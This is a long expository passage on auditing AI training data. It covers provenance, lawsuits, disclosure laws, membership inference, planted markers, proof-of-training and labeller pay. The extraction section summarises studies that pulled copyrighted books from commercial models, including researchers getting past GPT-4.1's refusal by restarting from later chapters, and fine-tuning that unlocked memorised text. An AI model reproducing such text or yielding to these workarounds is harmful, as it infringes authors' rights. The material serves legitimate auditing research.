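An auditor can detect a large omission from a list of training data by checking the list against the amount of computation used in training. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed. A model with 10 billion weights and 10 trillion listed tokens should need about 6 × 10²³ calculations. If the processor records show 7.2 × 10²³, the model may have been trained on 12 trillion tokens, and the auditor can ask the company about the other 2 trillion. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as having trained on some texts twice.

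Smaller omissions fall within the margin of error. Five million pirated books of 100,000 tokens each would make up only 5 percent of a 10-trillion-token training run, and a single novel would make up one part in a hundred million.

### Where the trail breaks

Records of a text's origin, or provenance, can get lost long before the text reaches a model. The table follows a short story from its author to a training run.

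| Stage | What happens | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Sells the story to an online magazine | The contract's limits on reuse, which only the author and the magazine can see |
| Website | A second site copies the story without permission | The author's name and the original address |
| Crawler | A program downloads the page from the second site | The site's terms on that day, unless the program saves them |
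| Dataset | A research group packages billions of pages under one licence | The different terms that apply to each page |
| Contractor | A data vendor mixes several datasets and sells the result | The names of the original datasets |
| Filter | The developer removes duplicates, headers and poor text | The copyright notice, and which of several copies it kept |
| Synthetic rewrite | A model turns the story into questions and answers | The wording that a text search would look for |
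| Training run | Software converts the text to tokens and shuffles it | The link between tokens and files, unless the developer keeps an index |

Cleaning training data can accidentally obscure where a book came from. Anthropic could delete duplicates while cleaning its training sets. If a developer has a bought and a pirated copy of the same book and deletes one without recording which it kept, nobody can later establish which copy the model was trained on. Anthropic also made a working copy, a cleaned copy and a tokenised copy of each book it selected, then copied the tokenised copy repeatedly during training. It admitted that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical.

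Synthetic rewriting probably makes training data harder to trace than any other step does. After the other steps, an auditor with the data can still search for a distinctive sentence. A rewrite may remove that sentence but keep the plot and characters, so the developer needs to record the source of each rewritten passage. If another company's model produced the rewrite, the auditor may also need that company's records.

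Renaming a dataset can also hide its source. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling in the consolidated cases against OpenAI, recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2018. The company made them into two datasets called Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In a filing in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), authors suing the company allege that its staff knew the datasets as "LibGen1" and "LibGen2". If so, the public names concealed a source that the internal names identified.

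OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022. It first told the authors it had deleted them because it no longer used them, then withdrew that explanation and treated its reasons as confidential legal advice. A magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the relevant messages private, but Stein overturned the ruling in February 2026. OpenAI recovered versions of the datasets and handed them over, although the authors say these are incomplete. An auditor without a court's backing would have had little chance of obtaining even these, so a developer that wants others to be able to check its claims should keep a copy of everything it trains on, or at least an index with fingerprints.

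### What audits of public datasets found

Outsiders can audit public datasets without asking anyone's permission. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. Many of the errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. The team found many of the missing licences in the original papers and web pages, which reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30 percent.

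The team's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2025), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80 percent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. A company could read every dataset licence correctly and still lack permission to use most of the content commercially. The table lists this gap at the dataset stage, where one licence covers pages with many different terms.

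A licence audit doesn't show whether the content is legal. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained partly on LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material, about one in 1.8 million entries. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. A random sample would have needed more than five million images for a 95 percent chance of including one. Thiel instead relied heavily on comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. This is far more efficient, but it finds only images that are already known or closely resemble known ones.

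LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Stanford. This supports the claim that the new version contains none of the listed links, but it may still link to abuse images that nobody has catalogued. The repair also did not change the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them.

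More recent work suggests that such problems are not limited to LAION. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined about 0.1 percent of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image and text pairs. Personal data was common enough for this small sample to reveal it. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and more than 800 job application documents. The collection's creators had used software to blur faces, but the team estimated that it missed about 102 million faces.

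All these audits were possible because the data were public. The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from lawsuits.

### The pirated libraries in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The authors' lawyers obtained internal messages, file catalogues and testimony that no model test could have produced. The district court used them to reconstruct how Anthropic built its library:

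- In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books.
- In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen.
- In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).
- From 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which contractors cut up and scanned.

The LibGen and PiLiMi collections came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs (standard book numbers), so the pirated books were unusually easy to identify. Finding out which books went into which model was harder. Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back in April 2025. The court held the resulting gaps against Anthropic because the company had the information and was asking for a ruling in its favour. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same rule for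 auditors.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on July 20, puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Despite the appeals, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of November 23, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

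The list has 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million pirated copies, because some books appeared several times and the settlement covers only those with a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. Some authors objected that the list left out eligible books. The court used the list to define who was in the settlement, without trying to establish that it was complete, and preserved everyone else's right to sue. This works well for ending a lawsuit, but the list is not a complete inventory of what Anthropic downloaded.

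In the settlement, Anthropic also states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. In the earlier ruling, the court found that Anthropic had trained models on parts of both collections. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. The released models could still have learned the same books from scanned copies, so Claude reciting a chapter of *The Lost Night* would not refute Anthropic's claim. Anthropic does not mention Books3 in the statement.

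Anthropic made this statement in a court settlement, where a falsehood could be very costly, so it deserves more weight than an ordinary company announcement. To verify it, an auditor would need the full list of training files for every released model and a way to tell a pirated file from a scan of the same book. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, which is as hard to verify as any other data deletion.

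### Inside OpenAI's inspection room

Other courts have let opposing parties examine training data directly. According to Futurism, lawyers for a group of authors including Sarah Silverman were the first outsiders to see OpenAI's training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that they had to inspect it in a secure room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or any other network. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that another judge ordered a developer to produce training data and told the parties to update their security protocol first.

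The New York Times and other news organisations found it harder to examine OpenAI's training data. Soon after the Times sued, it asked OpenAI for a list of every data sample in its training sets. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search those sets efficiently. The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set-up in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could run their own searches on OpenAI's laptops.

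The only detailed public accounts of what happened there come from the two sides. In a request for sanctions against OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches in progress, and later erased all their programs and results from one of the machines. The plaintiffs then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

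OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account of the erased results. The company says the Times requested a change to the machine, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have stored its work. It says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches. In both accounts, the investigators had kept their results on equipment controlled by the company they were investigating. An auditor should insist on separate storage and a log of every change the company makes to the machines.

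More seriously, the plaintiffs allege that the inspection may have been unnecessary. They say OpenAI could search its data all along and had already looked for their articles, partly through an internal effort called Project Giraffe, but hid this for two years. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when an OpenAI employee testified for a second time. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered the second session after finding the employee insufficiently prepared for the first (Wang, 2026, *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*).

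Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how capable the tools were. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Whoever is right, an auditor should begin by asking the engineers who would have built the developer's search tools for a list of existing tools and past searches.

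Even if every search had gone smoothly, the plaintiffs would have learned only whether OpenAI had used their articles. People suing a developer look for their own work and have little reason to pay for an inventory of everyone else's.

### The EU's summary and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data even without a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including users' data and synthetic data. They must also name the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies must name the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever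 is fewer. If providers licensed material from rights holders, they must say so and state the type of content, but they need not name the licensors.

A provider that scraped a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them. The small magazine that published the short story could easily be among the other 900,000, and then the summary would not show the story's author that the magazine had been scraped.

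California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to generative AI systems available to the state's residents. It requires developers to disclose where their data came from, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers can meet the requirement with a high-level summary. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator might learn a dataset's name and collection dates but not whether it included a particular drawing.

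Neither law requires an outside auditor to check the summary against the data. Under the AI Act's preamble, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, should monitor whether providers meet their obligations without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. An official can therefore see that a section is blank, but would not normally discover that a provider had left a pirate library out of the summary.

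The summaries still have some value as evidence, because once a company has published a description of its sources, a whistleblower or a document from a lawsuit can prove it false.

Enforcement is at an early stage in both places. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary for one of these older models is not yet a violation.

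xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is trying to overturn California's law, arguing that compulsory disclosure violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". In July the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeal court heard xAI's case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, so the law remained in force.

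California legislators have also considered a stricter bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the necessary information often does not exist and cannot realistically be obtained. This objection is strong for data collected years ago, and for ownership, since no register covers every text and image on the web, but it is weaker for new data. A crawler can record the address, date and fingerprint of each page it collects, and an author could then search that record for a page even if nobody had established who owned it.

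### Private certification

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by the former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models whose developers had permission to use their training data. Every copyrighted work must be the developer's own, licensed by contract from a rights holder, or available under a suitable open licence. Public-domain material is also allowed. Applicants must check that their suppliers had the rights they sold and keep records of the data used to train each model. At its launch Fairly Trained had certified nine companies, most of them in music, where a developer can license a whole catalogue at once.

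These criteria are stricter than US law as the *Bartz* court applied it. Fairly Trained does not accept fair use as a basis for training, and buying a printed novel does not give the buyer the author's consent to train on it. Both models in the opening thought experiment would therefore fail certification, even though the court would have objected only to how the company obtained the pirated copy. A customer comparing a certified model with one its developer calls "legally trained" should check which standard each claim refers to.

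The certificate addresses the right to use data more directly than either public summary does, but it is based mainly on the applicant's written submission. A developer that left a pirate library out of its submission could probably still get a certificate.

An auditor with more access could draw files at random from the developer's index and ask the rights holders listed there whether they had granted a licence. As with test logs, a sample of 60 would very probably expose a developer that lacked permission for 5 percent of the files, provided that the rights holders answered and knew what they had signed. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the index before training, then use remote attestation to show which files the training run read. That would be strong evidence that the run used no files outside the index. The auditor would still need receipts to find out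 whether the developer had bought or stolen its copy of a work such as a novel.

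## What a trained model reveals about its training data

Suppose a magazine suspects that a developer trained a model on its short stories without permission, and the developer has kept no index of its training data or provides one the magazine doesn't trust. An auditor can still examine the model. Membership inference, the guessing test that privacy auditors use, is a natural choice because a model tends to predict text it has learned from unusually well. But the auditor must also estimate how well this model would have predicted a story without having seen it.

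### Why membership inference falls short of proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can answer that question for a large commercial model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To accuse a developer convincingly, an auditor has to show that the test rarely accuses innocent developers. The test needs a low false positive rate.
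2. For a given story, this rate is the share of models that the test would flag even though their developers left the story out and did everything else the same.
3. Measuring the rate directly therefore requires a set of such comparison models.
4. Outsiders cannot produce them, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method. Even with both, retraining a large model many times would cost far too much.
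5. The substitutes that researchers have proposed do not measure the same rate.

Privacy auditors avoid this problem when they choose at random which records go into training, or train the comparison models themselves.

Most of the dispute is about the substitutes, the most common of which is text that the model cannot have seen. The magazine could run the test on 1,000 stories published after the model's release and, if the test flags ten, report a false positive rate of 1 percent. But newer stories mention newer events, and the model may predict them badly for that reason alone, so older stories that the developer never used might trigger the test much more often.

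Comparing different stories would be a mistake even without the age gap, because the accusation is about one particular story. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models trained without it would predict well by luck, though all of these models would predict every other unseen text badly. The true false positive rate for that text is 50 percent, but testing the models on the other texts would give an estimate of zero.

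An auditor can narrow the age gap by comparing texts from the month before the model's training cutoff with texts from the month after. This works only for texts from around that date, and the developer's announced cutoff may be wrong. The developer may also have stopped collecting stories from the magazine's website a year before the cutoff. The test would then find no sign that the developer used the recent stories, even if it had used all the older ones.

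Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts by comparing them with unpublished texts of the same kind, such as an author's drafts. Drafts are usually less polished than the final version, so a model may assign the published text a higher probability even if it was trained on neither. Other web pages also repeat details from published texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign the "Harry Potter" version a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia.

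Few authors set aside suitable texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating synthetic texts in the author's style, then correcting for the differences between these and the real ones. The paper acknowledges that generating text can introduce differences of its own, so an accused developer could reasonably question whether the correction removed them all.

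### Flawed benchmarks and stronger attacks

Differences of this kind also misled researchers about how well membership inference worked. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies of the problem, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In many benchmarks, the training texts differed so much from the comparison texts that a program could tell the two groups apart whether or not the model had learned from the training texts. When researchers removed those differences, the attacks became largely ineffective.

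Text that closely resembles the training data also causes false alarms. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flagged close neighbours of training examples as well as the examples themselves. They describe an auditor who presents such an attack to a judge, and an accused company that discredits it by demonstrating these errors. The magazine would face a similar problem if other websites had paraphrased its stories.

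More recent results are not much better. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) compares ten methods on five kinds of text from a model's original training. The average scores were 0.50 or 0.51, about the same as random guessing, and the best single result was 0.574.

Even a stronger attack has had only limited success. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random outside text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack also relies on reference models that the researchers trained themselves, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider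 cannot get for a commercial model.

Researchers can also run cleaner experiments on models whose training data are public, such as the OLMo family. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark designed to control for misleading differences between texts, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, an error rate measured on one model may not hold for another trained on different data. This is a good reason to reject membership inference as proof, but even a faint signal could help an auditor decide which files to request during an investigation.

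### Markers planted before publication

The magazine has a much better option if it prepares before publishing. It can generate 1,000 random strings of characters, pick one at random, and hide it in the story's web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. Later, the auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them, starting with the one the model predicts best.

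If the developer did not use the page, the model cannot depend on which string the magazine drew. The planted string is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places, however oddly the model behaves. For a test that accuses the developer when the string ranks among the top *k*,

false positive rate ≤ k / 1,000

First place would happen by chance at most once in 1,000 times, and a place in the top ten at most once in 100. The auditor should choose the cutoff rank, *k*, before looking at the ranking. The auditor does not need comparison models, because the calculation relies on the magazine's random draw and not on the randomness of training.

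A rate of 1 in 1,000 does not make the developer's guilt 99.9 percent certain. Imagine 10,000 cases in which the auditor initially sees a 10 percent chance that the developer used the page, and in which a marker that the model did learn from comes first half the time:

| | Cases | Marker ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer used the page | 1,000 | 500 |
| Developer did not use it | 9,000 | 9 |

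When the marker ranks first, the developer is guilty in 500 of 509 cases, or 98 percent. If the initial chance of guilt were only 1 percent, the figure would be about 83 percent. A second marker, drawn separately, would make the evidence much stronger, because both would rank first by chance only once in a million times. But a magazine that plants one marker in each of 1,000 stories should expect about one of them to rank first even if the developer used none of the stories, so the auditor has to count every test.

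The magazine also has to prove that it drew the marker fairly. Otherwise it could plant a plausible string and later invent 999 implausible ones. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full list in advance prevents this. If another site copies the page along with the hidden string, the test shows only that the developer used one of the copies. The auditor also needs the model's losses, which many commercial services don't reveal, so the developer may have to cooperate.

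Developers often clean web pages before training, which could remove a hidden string. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that subtly steer the topic of the text, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. This could help auditors detect when developers have trained on synthetic rewrites. But an AUC summarises performance over many thresholds, so it doesn't give the false positive rate at the threshold the auditor used, which an accused developer would want to know.

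The same reasoning can make the comparison with held-out twins valid if the author chooses at random which twin to publish. An author could write two equally good versions of 200 sentences and toss a coin for each pair. A model that never learned from the book should favour the published version in about 100 pairs, and the chance of it doing so in 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. This method suits obscure texts best, because a model could learn the published wording of a well-known text from quotations in reviews.

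A watermark spreads a random signal through the whole text. Software with a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones when it writes or rewords a passage. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, an auditor can detect it with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. One magazine contributes far less than that to a large model's original training, but it could make up a larger share of a fine-tuning dataset, which is much smaller.

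*Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses watermarks to detect whether a model was fine-tuned on particular text, and reports strong results on four datasets. It found no false positives in 12 combinations of model and dataset where the model had not learned from the watermarked text. Twelve tests without a false positive are still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 22 percent, so the case for the method rests mainly on its statistical design.

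### How much of a book a model can recite

Long verbatim passages also make comparison models unnecessary. If a writer had just four equally plausible choices for each word, there would be about 1,000 possible five-word phrases, but about 2 × 10²² possible 37-word passages. A model that reproduces a 37-word passage from a novel exactly has therefore almost certainly learned it, as long as the prompt didn't contain it. The passage also has to be distinctive, since a model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly without having memorised anything.

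Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, long. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models, giving each model only a short opening from the book. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

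| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and two books in the public domain. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more by starting again from later chapters. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and none could continue its opening.

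*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, and could reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its opening words.

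Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) later reported far more extraction in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by using a much looser measure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

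Liu and colleagues calculated the percentages by generating 100 versions of each excerpt and counting every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this method is invalid. Cooper, who co-wrote both earlier extraction studies, considers five words too short to rule out coincidence. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases, which a capable model could reassemble into a match. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but that doesn't catch words the model has rearranged.

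The team's own experiments partly support this criticism. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories, which they expected to unlock little memorised text, 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale* still counted as memorised under their measure. In their main test on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 77 percent of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6 percent were in runs of more than 50. The evidence of memorisation is much stronger for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain.

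Liu and colleagues respond to the worry about summaries by reporting a weak correlation between the amount of an excerpt's wording that appeared in its summary and the length of the longest match the model produced. They also report two controls, based on unrelated books, in which chance matches were well below their results. Cooper wants researchers to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. That control would be more convincing because it would include any help the summaries give.

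Even a complete recitation does not show which copy of a book the developer used. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. Even ignoring capitalization and punctuation, they found no match in either collection for roughly 13 percent of the passages of more than 150 words. Of the 81 books, 80 were in the pirated collections Books3 or LibGen. The team calls this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models learned from pirated books. It is better evidence that those models learned from whole books, since a developer could also have scanned printed copies.

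### Replaying parts of the training run

An auditor who distrusts a developer's records can test them against the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for this, which they call proof of training data:

1. Before training, the developer computes a fingerprint of every item in the dataset and combines the fingerprints into a single number, the seed.
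2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
4. Afterwards, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, checks a small sample of the data against every checkpoint, and retrains the model between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints to see whether it arrives at the reported weights.

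Without the seed, a developer could search for a respectable dataset, or rearrange the real one, until it seemed to lead to the finished weights. The seed makes this impractical because every change to the data reshuffles the order.

The sample check relies on a pattern that the team found in language models. A model predicts a text best, compared with text it hasn't seen, just after training on it, and then gradually forgets. If the developer really trained on certain documents between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the improvement should show up at the sixth. The team tested the procedure against several ways of cheating:

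| Cheat | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs to hide the data used early in the second | The weights jump, and later checkpoints show no memory of the data before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints show no sign of recent learning |
| Claiming data that the developer skipped | The model predicts the skipped texts no better than unseen ones |
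| Adding a lot of undeclared data | Retraining that part of the run leads to different weights |
| Adding a modest amount of undeclared data in a few places | Usually nothing |

The sample check cannot reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Retraining can reveal it, but only if the verifier retrains the segment of the run that included the data. The team's main experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and divided the run into 18 segments. If a developer hid data in one segment and left no suspicious jump in the weights, a verifier who retrained two segments at random would have an 11 percent chance of picking that segment.

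Randomness in the hardware also makes small additions to the training data harder to detect. Even with identical data, code and seed, two runs end with slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match. The error is the distance between the retrained and reported weights, divided by the average distance that the two runs moved from the previous checkpoint. If repeat runs on the same data differ by 2 percent, the verifier might accept any error below 3 percent, and undeclared data that shifts the weights by less than that would pass. A single novel would be far too small to notice. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

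The sample checks use about 1.3 percent as much computing power as the original training. Retraining would add about 5.6 percent for each segment in the GPT-2 experiment, and the verifier would need hardware that can reproduce the run closely. The developer also has to trust the verifier with its data and weights.

The team tested checkpoints only from models with up to a billion parameters and gave no mathematical guarantee that a more sophisticated method of cheating would fail. The procedure also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the model does during training and so cannot determine the seed in advance. This is a large gap because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for an important part of training.

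### The state of zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, replace the verifier's spot checks with a mathematical guarantee and keep the data secret. The developer would commit to a dataset and prove that training on it produced the committed weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that this is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model because training takes many steps, each dependent on the one before, and often involves randomness. The survey also describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves the training and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs.

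The proofs are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 experiment, would take more than six months, and each training step of a modern language model involves much more computation. Other work covers simpler models. *ZKBoost* (2026), for example, provides proofs of training for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

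Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT certifies only the finished model's results, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training steps. It therefore doesn't prove what data a developer used, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For the main components of the calculation, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second.

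This could still help the magazine. An auditor could request proven losses for the planted marker and its 999 alternatives, and rank them without seeing the weights. This would avoid the objection about false positives, which applies to Liang and colleagues' suggestion of using the loss on a single text as a sign of memorisation. At 50 seconds each, the 1,000 proofs would take about 14 hours.

### When a developer denies using something

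None of these methods works nearly as well for showing that a work was absent from the training data. Ahmed and colleagues also tried to extract *The Duchess War*, a novel that appears in Books3, and failed at the first step with all four models. They got the same result with the control novel, which was published too late for any of the models to have trained on it. The developers may have left *The Duchess War* out, or the models may have trained on it without memorising it.

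Planted markers can provide some evidence that a model was not trained on the marked text, if the auditor knows how often training on a marker makes it detectable. If a marker reaches the top 1 percent of its list 30 percent of the time when a model has trained on it, the chance that a model trained on 20 separate markers would place none of them in the top 1 percent is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. But nobody outside the company knows this rate for a commercial model. The developer may also have removed the markers and kept the stories.

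To support a denial properly, the developer has to account for everything the model learned from. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a data trust that would license a shared dataset to developers and would want to confirm that they used nothing else. A developer could train on its own private data first and then on the trust's. The trust could ask for checkpoints from the whole training run, but verifying all of them would mean repeating the training, and verifying only a few could miss a small amount of added data.

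Remote attestation of the whole run, from random starting weights to the finished model, would reveal such an addition, but the developer must set it up before training starts. Even then, the auditor would have to search the files for the disputed novel and could miss a rewritten version.

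## The people who label data and moderate content

The translation company also claimed that it paid the translators who corrected its model, which would be true even if they earned a cent a page. A claim about labour is worth auditing only if it specifies who did the work, which contractors hired them, what they earned and for how many hours, how much disturbing material they saw, and how they could complain.

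Auditors cannot tell from testing the finished model how labellers were paid or treated, just as they cannot tell whether a novel in the training data was bought or pirated. If one contractor pays its labellers $1.50 an hour, another pays $15, and both return identical labels, the developer gets the same model from either set. Exhausted labellers may make more mistakes, but unclear instructions also cause mistakes, so bad labels are at most a reason to ask about working conditions.

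Most of the evidence is outside the developer:

| Part of the claim | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Staff lists, platform accounts | Contractor |
| Which contractors | Contracts and subcontracts | Developer for the first contractor, each contractor for the next |
| Pay and hours | Payslips, bank records, login times | Contractor and workers |
| Exposure | The texts or images each person received | Contractor, sometimes the developer |
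| Complaints | Complaint files, counselling bookings, interviews | Contractor, workers and unions |

Content moderators, who review posts on platforms such as Facebook and remove those that break the rules, often work for the same contractors as data workers. Most of the court cases described below are about moderators.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, covers one such contractor, Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya. OpenAI wanted a tool to detect violent, hateful and sexually abusive text, and needed labelled examples to train it. From November 2021 it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, which about three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

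OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The gap between the two figures doesn't show how much Sama kept as profit, and an auditor would need Sama's accounts to work that out.

The workers and the company also disagreed about basic facts, most of which records could settle:

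| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's answer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Logs from the labelling software |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Payslips and working hours for the whole team |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time | Bookings, attendance and refused requests |

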